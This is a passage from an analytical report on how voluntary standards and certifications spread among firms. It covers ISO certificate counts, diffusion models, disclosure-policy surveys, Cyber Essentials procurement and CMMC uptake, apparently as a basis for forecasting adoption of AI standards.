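ISO 9001 passed one million certificates in 2009 (Quality Digest, *ISO 9001 Certifications Top 1M Mark*, 2010). In 2017 the total fell 4% to 1.06 million, according to *The value of ISO certification* by Britain's Chartered Quality Institute. A new edition may have contributed to that fall. ISO had revised the standard in 2015 and given firms three years to switch, but by the end of 2016 only 80,596 certificates, or 7%, were for the new edition (ISO, 2017). Some firms probably dropped their certification when they had to switch. ISO launched another edition in September 2026 (Wright, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*, 2026), so a similar dip is possible before 2030.

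In the United States the decline has lasted much longer. Kline puts the American peak at around 45,000 ISO 9001 certificates in 2006. The 2024 count was 28,783, or fewer than one for every 200 American firms with employees.

ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001 are among the most successful management-system standards, so a forecast based only on them will be too optimistic. GlobalSTD's summary covers 16 such standards. The top three, which include ISO 45001 for safety at work, hold 91% of the certificates, while half of the 16 have fewer than 10,000 each worldwide. The business continuity standard has 4,595, the supply-chain security standard has 322, and the standard for collaborative business relationships has 110. Some of these standards suit only a few industries and some are fairly new, but business continuity concerns almost any firm, and its standard came out in 2012.

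Fast early growth is a poor guide to how widely a standard will eventually be adopted. Certificates for ISO 50001, on energy management, rose by 332% in the standard's second year, by ISO's count. Thirteen years after publication, it had 38,482 certificates, less than 3% of the ISO 9001 total. Certificates for ISO 45001 rose by 392% in 2020, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published*, and later passed half a million. But ISO 45001 replaced an older British standard to which many firms were already certified, and CQI notes that they had until September 2021 to switch. Much of its early growth therefore came from firms replacing their old certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such predecessor, so ISO 50001 is the better comparison.

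### Uptake by size of firm

The ISO Survey does not record how many people a certified firm employs, so evidence on small firms must come from other sources. In its 2024 evaluation of Cyber Essentials, Pye Tait Consulting also asked organisations whether they used ISO/IEC 27001.

| Size band | Current and lapsed Cyber Essentials holders | Organisations that had never held it |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 14% | 4% |
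| Small | 26% | 6% |
| Medium | 36% | 17% |
| Large | 38% | 25% |

The differences by firm size are believable, but the percentages are too high to be certification rates. If 4% of Britain's 1.15 million micro firms with employees held the certificate, that would be 46,000 firms. No country except China had more than 6,758 in 2024, counting firms of all sizes. Even 1% would be too high. As with Cyber Essentials, some firms probably claimed the standard without being certified, and only about six respondents make up the 4%.

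In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind (2021) searched the websites of more than 900,000 German firms and found that 2,664 (0.3%) mentioned the standard. Many of these firms were referring to a certified partner, such as a data centre, rather than their own certificate. Larger and more innovative firms were more likely to be certified. Almost half of the certified firms sold information and communications services.

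This method has gaps, since a firm can hold a certificate without advertising it or leave an expired one on its site. But it covers far more firms than a survey can, and it also picks up firms that cite a supplier's certificate in place of their own, which will be common with AI. For example, an accountancy firm may state on its website that its model supplier is certified and think it need do nothing more.

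### S-curves

Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

N is the number of certificates at time t, dN/dt is how fast that number is rising, and K is the ceiling at which growth stops. The proportional growth rate at the start, when N is tiny compared with K, is r. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K. Franceschini, Galetto and Gianni (2004) fitted this curve to ISO 9000 certificates in European countries, and Marimon, Casadesús and Heras (2006) applied it to ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 internationally.

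Frank Bass's model of 1969, originally for sales of household goods, separates two reasons for adopting. In terms of uptake rates, it is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(m − F).

Here F is the share of firms that have adopted by time t, and m is the share that ever will, so m − F is the share still to adopt. Each of those firms has a yearly chance of adopting that depends on the coefficients p and q. The first covers outside influences, such as a government campaign or a new contract rule. The second covers influence from other adopters, which grows as F rises. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q × m.

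Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, averaged 213 sets of Bass estimates, largely for consumer goods, and got 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. Those figures are for adoption measured as a fraction of eventual adopters, so q × m equals 0.38 in the equation above. If 5% of firms will eventually adopt, q is 7.6. Uptake would then be 0.75% after three years and 4.1% after ten, with the fastest growth shortly after year six. That looks too quick for a security certificate, because the number of new firms joining Cyber Essentials each year was still rising in the scheme's twelfth year.

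Most published fits for ISO standards use the logistic curve, but its ceiling is hard to estimate. For example, exactly one logistic curve passes through the ISO/IEC 27001 counts for 2008 (9,246), 2016 (33,290) and 2024 (96,709). It has a growth rate of about 0.17 per year and a ceiling of about 270,000 certificates. The ceiling would be 175,000 if the 2024 count had been 10% lower, and 503,000 if it had been 10% higher. Changes in reporting have moved these totals by far more than 10%, so a ceiling estimated this way is close to a guess until growth has clearly slowed.

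Neither model accounts for firms giving up their certificates, which is a problem because certificates must be renewed. Marimon, Heras and Casadesús added a decline phase in a 2009 paper, and the American record suggests it was needed. Even a model that fits the data well cannot show why firms adopted the standard. If a large buyer starts requiring a certificate and its suppliers comply over several years, the pattern of adoption can look the same as if firms had imitated each other.

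### Who certifies, and why

Comparing countries helps to separate the causes of certification. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) studied ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, when the worldwide total rose roughly tenfold. It found that certification in a country depended on the state, on foreign multinationals and on certification among the country's trading partners. It also found that countries with similar positions in world trade influenced each other even when they traded little together, which fits firms copying their competitors.

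Country totals cannot show which firms in a country certify. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) examined which American factories obtained ISO 14001. Factories were more likely to certify when their buyers were far away or abroad, and so had more trouble checking how the factories were run. As in the used-car market, buyers could not easily judge what they were getting, and a certificate partly remedied this. The certificate was better evidence that a factory had a management system and was trying to improve than that it was cleaner to begin with, since it did not pick out factories that were already cleaner.

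On this account, the accountancy practice has only a weak reason to certify if most of its clients are local and know the partners. A ten-person company selling an AI hiring tool to strangers in five countries has a much stronger one. Deployers that sell AI products to distant customers should therefore certify earlier than deployers of the same size that use AI internally. Mirtsch and colleagues' finding about information and communications firms is consistent with this, although those firms also handle more data and have more technical staff.

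Recent evidence on small firms is more limited. A 2025 survey by IFAN, an international federation of standards users, drew 861 responses, most from small and medium-sized firms and most from European organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, and that regulation and supplier requirements drove much of the day-to-day use. Everyone who answered was already interested in standards, so the survey may explain why organisations use them but cannot measure how common that use is.

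The reasons for staying out are similar to those for Cyber Essentials. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 258 people about Common Criteria, a certificate for the security of individual products. Barriers included high cost, slow evaluation and the fact that the certificate was not a key driver of purchase decisions. 46% agreed that certification was difficult because no approved security profile existed for their type of product, and one respondent said there was no method for products that deliver some of their security from the cloud. Common Criteria covers products, not management systems, and the researchers recruited heavily among people already involved with it. Still, any standard for a fast-moving technology could fall behind in the same way.

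### What certified firms do between audits

Olivier Boiral, who has interviewed people on both sides of the audit, compares ISO certificates to academic degrees in *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012). He describes organisations that cram before an audit, as students do before an exam, and care more about the certificate than about learning anything. Their adoption is symbolic. Each year they improve documents and records for the auditor's visit, then staff go back to working as before. Interviews can establish that this happens, but not how often.

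Customers seem to affect how thoroughly certified firms implement a standard. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China. Firms implemented the standard more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to penalise failure, as the earlier cost comparison would predict. All the firms had passed an audit, so passing one did not ensure that they implemented the standard equally thoroughly.

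Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation found that, among a weighted group of 53 organisations that used ISO/IEC 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. This figure does not prove symbolic adoption in security. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 55%, even if the sample was random. The other 58% did not necessarily meet all the controls, since some may not have known whether they did.

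Firms can fall short in this way without pretending, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets each firm choose its own scope and controls. A firm could run its management system honestly and still take 20 days to update some machines, when Cyber Essentials allows 14. But the result shows that a firm with the harder certificate may still lack the basics. Similarly, a certified management system for AI would not by itself establish that someone checks the assistant's answers.

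There is also good evidence that certification is linked to better performance. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) followed more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others, even after allowing for past emissions, past compliance and facilities' choice to join. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates also fell slightly. Better-run companies may still have been more likely to certify, but the matching makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference.

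A newer project, led by the Standards Council of Canada, covered 83 countries from 1999 to 2022. Fiction Talk's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), which reads as a reposted press release, reports that a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is much weaker evidence than the facility data. Industrial modernisation could have led to both more certificates and lower emissions, and the announcement coincided with ISO's launch of a new edition of the standard.

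The comparisons for security are less encouraging. Pye Tait Consulting cites a government survey in which 69% of organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 said their board considers cyber risk in wider business decisions, against 66% of those with Cyber Essentials, a much less demanding standard. Among businesses with at least 500 employees, 30% of ISO/IEC 27001 holders covered cyber security in their annual reports, compared with 31% of all such businesses. However, these are both weak measures of whether a firm's systems are secure.

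Who pays auditors partly determines whether they can be trusted to notice a lapse. A firm normally chooses and pays its own certification body, and Kline reports suspicions that some ISO 9001 auditors work less thoroughly because their pay has stagnated. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The audits were compulsory and measured emissions rather than checking paperwork,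 but a firm that hires its own ISO auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

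## Secure-development guidance: uptake where there is no certificate

Nobody keeps a record of which firms follow guidance, as certification bodies do for the firms they certify, and a firm can follow only part of a code without telling anyone. Three of the four AI standards have no established certificate, so their uptake will be just as hard to count. The available substitutes are surveys of awareness, public pledges, and practices that an outsider can check on a firm's website.

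### Surveys of awareness

The British code most similar to the AI code is DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice*, published on 7 May 2025, about three months after the AI code. It sets 14 voluntary principles for firms that develop or sell software. In DSIT's Breaches Survey that autumn, 22% of businesses recognised the software code when an interviewer named it.

| Size band | Software Security Code (May 2025) | Cyber Governance Code (April 2025) | Cyber Essentials (2014) |
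|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| Small | 23% | 18% | 25% |
| Medium | 29% | 32% | 56% |
| Large | 51% | 51% | 64% |
| All | 22% | 16% | 17% |

On these figures, more micro firms had heard of a months-old code for software suppliers than of Cyber Essentials, which was eleven years old. That is hard to believe, since most micro firms do not sell software. The code's generic name could sound familiar to anyone who has seen advice about software security.

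Let a be the share of firms that know the code, and g the share of the others that say they know it. The share that say yes in the survey is then a + g(1 − a). For micro firms, that share is 21%, which means that 7% know the code if g is 15%, but only about 1% if g is 20%. For large firms, the corresponding estimates are 42% and 39%. False recognition therefore distorts the figures for small firms most. DSIT could estimate g by adding an invented code to its list.

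Of the businesses that recognised at least one piece of government cyber guidance or publicity, 46% said they had done nothing in response and 38% reported making a change. The most common change was to hire an outside security provider (10%). These answers cover all the government's cyber guidance, so they cannot show whether the code has led anyone to write safer software. DSIT also invites firms that use the code to fill in a monitoring survey, but only the keener ones are likely to reply.

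There is better evidence that firms use guidance without seeking a certificate. In Pye Tait Consulting's 2024 evaluation, 13% of organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials said they had used its free guidance or tools to strengthen their own security. The share was 10% among micro organisations, 8% among small, 20% among medium and 19% among large. Because the sample overrepresented larger organisations, the share among all British firms with employees would be nearer 10%. That is roughly 140,000 firms, more than four times the number of organisations certified at the time.

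Free guidance may therefore reach many more small firms than the certificate. Its use also seems to be more even across firm sizes, as large organisations were only about twice as likely as micro ones to have used it. But nobody checked the answers, and a firm could say it had used the guidance after reading one page. Some of the evenness may also come from firms of all sizes saying yes too readily.

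### A practice anyone can look up

The best long-run data on uptake of voluntary security guidance cover a single practice, publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. In such a policy, a company tells researchers who find a flaw in a product, such as a smart doorbell, whom to contact and what it will do next. Britain recommended these policies in a voluntary code for makers of connected consumer devices in October 2018, and they became compulsory for devices sold in the country on 29 April 2024.

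Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has counted these policies every year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Its researchers list the makers of best-selling devices at large retailers around the world, then look for a policy on each maker's website. They also check whether makers with a policy give timelines for acknowledging and fixing a reported flaw, as the British law requires. The figures below come from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024).

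| Year | British rules | Makers with a reporting route | Makers that also give timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Voluntary code published in October | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | Voluntary | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | Voluntary | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | Voluntary | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | Voluntary | 27.1% | |
| 2023 | Voluntary, law already passed | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | Law in force from April | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | Law in force | 40.5% | 27.7% |

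In the first four years, the share of makers with a policy rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year. It fell in 2023 because the sample grew from 332 makers to 446, and the added makers were less likely to have a policy. The number with a policy still rose, from 90 to 107.

Even this slow growth may overstate the effect of voluntary guidance, because some makers probably acted in expectation of a law. The Foundation was using its figures to argue for compulsory rules by early 2020, according to IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020), and Parliament passed the law in December 2022. After about five years of voluntary guidance, and with a law on the way, three-quarters of makers still had not published a vulnerability disclosure policy, which can be a single web page.

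The share then rose by 11.6 points in 2024, the year the law took effect. This was a much faster rise than in any voluntary year, and the 2023 and 2024 samples were nearly the same. Neve and Rogers point out that the 2024 figure matches a forecast from the earlier trend, which might suggest that the law made little difference, but that forecast was for the original, smaller group of makers.

The timelines are stronger evidence that the law mattered. Among makers with a policy, the share giving timelines rose from 39% in 2023 to 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. A general growth of interest in security would not obviously explain such a quick rise in this one detail. Panesar and colleagues also found that some new policies cite the British law.

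Copper Horse separately checked the makers of popular devices at a few retailers in each market.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56% (23 of 41) | 73% (55 of 75) | 86% (70 of 81) |
| The EU | 57% (38 of 67) | 61% (43 of 70) | 77% (58 of 75) |
| The United States | 38% (22 of 58) | 45% (29 of 64) | 78% (35 of 45) |

British retailers started level with those in the EU and pulled ahead in the year of the law. The samples are small, so the gap could be due to chance, and the comparison is blurred because a policy published for British customers is visible to everyone. By 2025 the other two markets had narrowed the gap. Some of that year's rise may be due to a new cap of 15 makers per retailer, which would favour well-known brands.

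These shares are about twice the overall figure of 40.5%, which gives a little-known maker of smart plugs the same weight as Samsung. The share of customers who buy from a maker with a policy is probably much higher than the share of makers that have one. Similarly, if the biggest deployers of AI adopt standards first, many people could benefit even if few firms adopt them.

Growth slowed to 4.9 points in 2025, although the law remained in force. Panesar and colleagues give enough detail to separate adoption from turnover in the sample. About 24 makers gained a policy and five lost one, while the 35 that left the sample seem to have had none. Adoption alone would have raised the share by about four points. Departures added about three points, but the 68 makers that joined the sample cancelled out most of that gain because only 16 had a policy. In a market with many new firms, more firms have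 to keep adopting a standard just to hold its share steady, and AI deployment is likely to be such a market for some years.

The remaining 59.5% were not necessarily breaking the law, because the sample is worldwide and many of these makers may not sell in Britain. A straight line through the data reaches full coverage in about 2040, but a year earlier the same method gave 2045. Neither date is very reliable, since adoption may level off below 100% and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a policy from the end of 2027.

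A published policy can also be symbolic adoption. The exercise-bike company Peloton had a policy on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for other firms, but met the platform's recommended response times for only 11% of reports. The barbecue maker Weber met them for 33%. Tefal's product manuals gave the address of a policy page that no longer loaded. The count measures whether a firm has published a policy, which is easy to see, but is weak evidence of whether anyone reads the reports.

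### Pledges to build secure software

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the *Secure by Design Pledge* for makers of business software. Signatories commit to a good-faith effort towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, an end to default passwords, and a published vulnerability disclosure policy. The pledge, which is still voluntary, began with 68 companies and later passed 250, by CISA's count. The agency listed 367 signatories by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

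Those numbers are of little use for measuring uptake, because there are many thousands of software companies and no agreed count of how many the pledge is meant for. Signing also requires little of a company. CISA explains that each company decides how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate that it has, and that it can start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* noted at the launch that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA would have little recourse against companies that picked the ones they liked.

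Evidence of progress comes mostly from the companies themselves. After six months, the signatories that journalists contacted reported significant security improvements, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects companies' accounts, with a disclaimer that the agency does not endorse them. Jack Cable, a CISA official, told The Record that the agency was tracking progress internally. Officials did not intend to remove signatories that fell behind, so the list can grow even if many companies do nothing further.

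There appears to be no independent count of how many signatories have met all seven goals. An outsider could at least check which signatories publish a disclosure policy and compare them with similar companies that never signed. Without such a comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the pledge changed what companies do or attracted those that were already careful.

The wider record since then is discouraging. In its August 2026 review, CISA found that 41.5% of the flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, adds that too many software makers have moved too slowly. The 41.5% figure does not show whether the pledge worked, because the catalogue includes older flaws and products from companies that never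 signed.

Britain has a much smaller scheme of this kind for its software code. Thirteen large firms, including Cisco, Sage and Santander, signed up as the first "ambassadors" in January 2026, according to DIGIT. They promise to follow and promote the code. Firms of that size need the least persuasion, so the list doesn't help predict what a ten-person software company will do.

### NIST's framework and the federal form

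NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is free guidance for organisations that write software. It covers preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, finding flaws before release, and responding to those found later. NIST does not certify anyone against it, and there is no register of the firms that use it.

For a while, the US government, a large software buyer, tried to make following the framework's practices a condition of sale to federal agencies. An executive order of May 2021 led to a 2022 rule that agencies must obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. The statement was a self-declaration that the producer followed secure-development practices drawn from NIST's framework. CISA finalised a standard version, the Common Form, in March 2024.

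The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Then, on 23 January 2026, the White House budget office cancelled the requirement itself. Its director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" in the memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still ask for the form, and the memo still lists NIST's framework as a reference, but each agency now decides for itself.

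No public count of completed forms seems to exist, so it is hard to say how much the rule changed what software makers did. "Unproven" was fair in that sense, though nobody showed that the rule had failed either. The final form came almost three years after the executive order, and agencies had to collect it for less than two years. A forecaster who assumed in 2024 that federal demand would keep spreading the framework until 2030 would have been wrong within two years.

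### Why some guidance spreads

Making a practice cheap helps, but the disclosure policies show that it is not enough. During the voluntary years, makers could use free templates and guides, and could pay a platform such as HackerOne to handle reports for them. Only 8% of makers used such a platform in 2025. Most makers without a policy presumably saw no reason to have one, even at little cost.

Small firms also need the help to come from someone they already use. In the Breaches Survey, 27% of businesses named an outside IT or security consultant as a source of advice, while 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. Interviewees at smaller firms said they left decisions to their IT provider. Guidance that a supplier builds into its product or service could therefore spread much further than a document each firm has to find and interpret. For example, if the accountancy practice's AI assistant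 came with access to client files switched off, the practice would follow that piece of advice without having to read it.

When outsiders can see whether firms follow a practice, critics can name those that don't, though some firms still don't change. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has checked smart-home companies for three years. *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, October 2026) reported that 84% of 80 makers had an easily found security contact and two-thirds had a formal disclosure programme. But seven companies still had no contact after Consumer Reports had named them in both previous years. Two others had added one since 2025, which Higginbotham thinks may be a response to the EU's new reporting rules.

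Buyers who ask about security seem to have more influence. Panesar and colleagues also track 48 makers of connected equipment for businesses, and 44 of them (92%) have a disclosure policy, although the British law covers consumer products. Business customers are more likely to question a supplier about security. But these makers may also be larger or have more security staff, so their customers may not explain the whole gap between 92% and 40.5%.

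Most small buyers do not ask about security when they buy software, or do not insist on it. Only 22% of businesses in the Breaches Survey said security mattered to a large extent in these purchases, compared with 54% of medium firms and 69% of large ones. One medium-sized firm told interviewers it had pointed out the lack of multi-factor authentication in a customer-records system but bought the system anyway.

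Most of the measures the AI guidance recommends for deployers are also harder to see than a disclosure policy. The accountancy practice could publish a page stating that an accountant checks every answer its assistant drafts. A client could find the page and ask other firms for the same, but could not easily tell whether anyone actually checked the answers.

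## Procurement: what happens when buyers require a standard

A buyer can make a voluntary standard nearly compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. Such clauses have led firms in both Britain and the United States to get certified when they probably would not have otherwise. But few firms face these clauses, and in July 2026 the American government suspended the next phase of the most ambitious one. That phase would have required many contractors to pass an outside audit starting that November.

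### From clause to certificate

Suppose a council wants to hire the 30-person accountancy practice, and the contract requires a security certificate. If the certificate costs £4,000 a year and saves the practice £1,200 in expected losses, as in the earlier example, the contract must bring in at least £2,800 a year in profit to cover the difference. At a 10% profit margin, that means £28,000 a year in fees.

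The deadline for certification also matters. If the council accepts bids only from certified firms, the practice has to pay for certification before it knows whether it has won. With a one-in-four chance of winning, it would need a contract worth £112,000 a year to break even. If the winner can certify after the decision, a contract worth £28,000 a year is enough.

Some suppliers will leave rather than certify, which makes a requirement look more effective than it is. For example, a buyer might have 100 suppliers, ten of them certified. After it starts requiring certification, 60 more certify and 30 stop selling to it. All its remaining suppliers are now certified, but 30 of the original 100 firms have not adopted the standard.

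A clause reaches many more firms if suppliers must pass it on to their subcontractors. If a department has 100 contractors, each with four subcontractors that each use two more firms, the clause could cover 1,300 firms instead of 100. The real number would be lower, because the same firms tend to appear in several supply chains.

For the whole economy, the uptake that a requirement causes is roughly

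s × k,

where s is the share of firms that face the requirement, directly or through another supplier, and k is the share of those firms that certify because of it. A strict clause can raise k close to 1. It does nothing for the many firms that never sell to such a buyer, so s usually sets the limit.

### Britain's rule for government suppliers

Since October 2014, British central government has required Cyber Essentials for some contracts, mainly those that involve sensitive information or certain technical services. The current rule, Procurement Policy Note 014 (PPN 014), replaced two earlier notes to match new procurement law but did not change the policy, according to Mccormack of the Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing body.

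The rule leaves buyers some discretion. They should ask for the certificate only where it is relevant to the contract and proportionate to the risk. A supplier without one can still bid if a competent independent party verifies that it has equivalent controls. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not automatically count, because its scope may be too narrow. Suppliers on Crown Commercial Service agreements need the evidence by the time they enter a contract that involves receiving data, so a firm may be able to wait until it has won some work before getting it.

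The assessment itself is cheap. Mccormack gives a starting price of £320 plus VAT for a micro firm, or about £1,400 for the Plus level. Preparation usually costs more than the fee, but the average total that micro firms reported in 2023, £1,894, is still small compared with most government contracts.

Even so, certification bodies had issued only 405 certificates five months after the rule took effect. In the year to June 2026, applicants named a government contract as their reason for about 5,300 standard certificates, equal to 0.4% of British firms with employees. That is probably an underestimate, since firms' stated reasons often change when they renew. In Pye Tait Consulting's 2023 evaluation, 34% of holders had first certified for a public-sector contract. If that share applied to all current certificates, about 15,700 would belong to holders who first certified for that reason, equal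 to 1.1% of firms.

After 12 years, a stable and inexpensive government requirement seems to account for uptake of around 1%. That figure mostly reflects how few firms face the clause, and it is little evidence of how firms respond when they do.

### When large companies require it

Private buyers could reach many more firms, and large buyers seem to be requiring standards more often. In DSIT's Breaches Survey, the share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Among businesses of all sizes, the latest figure was only 3%.

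The latest sample includes 155 large firms, so a rise of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But this survey's estimates of yearly changes have been too large before, so the true increase may be smaller.

The certificate counts suggest that many of these requirements are narrow. If 26% of Britain's 8,335 large firms require Cyber Essentials, that is about 2,200 companies. If each required it of just 20 suppliers that no other company covered, those suppliers would account for almost every standard certificate in the country. Applicants named a commercial contract as the reason for only about 5,700 certificates, fewer than three for each of the 2,200 companies. Some firms that certified "to give customers confidence" were surely responding to a request too. Still, many large companies probably apply the requirement to only a few critical suppliers, share suppliers with each other,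 or do not enforce it.

In October 2025, ministers wrote to leading British companies asking them, among other things, to use Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook* then explained how. A company can require the certificate when it renews contracts, score certified bidders higher, help suppliers with the cost, or simply tell them about the scheme. It should also decide what happens if a certificate lapses during the contract, and whether suppliers must impose the same condition on their subcontractors.

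The government's Cyber Resilience Pledge lets companies commit publicly to this kind of step. The number of signatories will be a poor measure of its effect, as with CISA's pledge for software makers. A company that covers its ten most critical suppliers would count the same as one that covers 2,000. A better measure would be how many of a signatory's suppliers held certificates before and after it signed. Companies can check this fairly easily with a tool from IASME that handles up to 5,000 suppliers at a time.

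The largest known private requirement comes from the wealth manager St James's Place, which asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. These firms advise clients on its behalf, so a partner that refused would risk losing most or all of its income. In the earlier cost comparison, M (the profit from customers who insist on the standard) is nearly all of a partner's profit. Few ordinary buyers have that much power over their suppliers.

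One such buyer can still visibly affect national figures. If all 2,800 firms complied and each held its own certificate, they would make up 18% of the 15,185 Plus certificates issued in the year to June 2026. A forecaster who saw Plus certificates jump might mistake one company's policy change for a general trend.

St James's Place told the NCSC that security incidents had fallen by around 80%, and attributed this to the controls. The controls may well explain part of the fall, but the account does not compare the partners with similar firms that had no such requirement. A company that introduces a requirement after a bad period would probably see some improvement anyway.

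### CMMC: a much more expensive requirement

The US defence department relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Many of these companies handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical drawings. Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow a NIST security standard with 110 requirements, compared with five controls in Cyber Essentials.

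For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation. The sample was small and may not have been random. If it was random, the chance of finding all ten in violation would have been only about 6% even if only a quarter of all contractors complied.

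The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, was the department's answer. It has three levels:

| Level | For contractors that handle | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical such information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

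A firm at any level must also confirm each year that it still complies. Phase I began on 10 November 2025, when contracts started to require self-assessments. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many Level 2 firms to hire an outside assessor.

CSIS reports that the defence department estimated a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover preparation, documents and staff time. Spread over three years, the total is about $34,000 a year, equal to the entire profit on $340,000 of annual sales at a 10% margin. The assessor's share alone is more than 20 times the yearly fee for a basic Cyber Essentials assessment of a micro firm.

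That estimate assumes that the firm already meets all 110 requirements, as its contracts oblige it to. Many firms do not, and they may need new systems, encryption and security staff. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that a small firm's total costs could reach about $593,800 per certification. A company bidding for its first defence contract may have to find this money before it can compete, while an established contractor may already have the systems.

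#### How many contractors certified

Assessors began issuing Level 2 certificates in early 2025. The early counts below come from ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), and the February 2026 count comes from Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. The April count comes from PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026), and the August count comes from The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits the assessors. The last column assumes that 76,000 firms would need an outside assessment, the low end of the range in the department's plans.

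| Date | Level 2 certificates | New certificates per month since previous count | Share of 76,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 89 | | 0.1% |
| July 2025 | 269 | 60 | 0.4% |
| February 2026 | 896 | 90 | 1.2% |
| April 2026 | About 1,100 | 100 | 1.4% |
| June 2026 | About 1,600 | 250 | 2.1% |
| August 2026 | About 2,000 | 200 | 2.6% |

Using the upper end of the range, 80,000 firms, makes little difference to the uptake rate. A company announcement on Business Wire cites a much higher Cyber AB estimate of 118,000 firms, which would put August uptake at 1.7%.

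When the department suspended Phase II, less than four months before it was due to start, about 98% of the firms expected to need a certificate did not have one. Not all of them needed one by November 2026, because the department did not plan to extend CMMC to all covered contracts until November 2028. But contractors had known the timetable since at least September 2025. Some were presumably hoping for a delay, and those that waited saved a lot of money. Suppliers now have good reason to wait again the next time a buyer announces an expensive requirement with a distant deadline.

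Weak demand seems to have limited the number of assessments more than a shortage of assessors did, at least in February 2026. Only 110 assessments were in progress that month, although there had been 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. That is about one assessment per organisation, but the figure might not include firms with a booking for later in the year. GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors.

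The shortage would have become serious later. From February to August 2026, assessors issued about 184 certificates a month. Because certificates last three years, that pace could keep at most about 6,600 firms certified at a time, or 9% of the 76,000 expected to need certification. Keeping all of them certified would take about 2,100 assessments a month, more than 11 times as many. The Cyber AB listed more than 1,100 certified assessors by August 2026, and the number was growing quickly. It expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028, but nobody can now test that forecast.

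#### How the requirement spread to subcontractors

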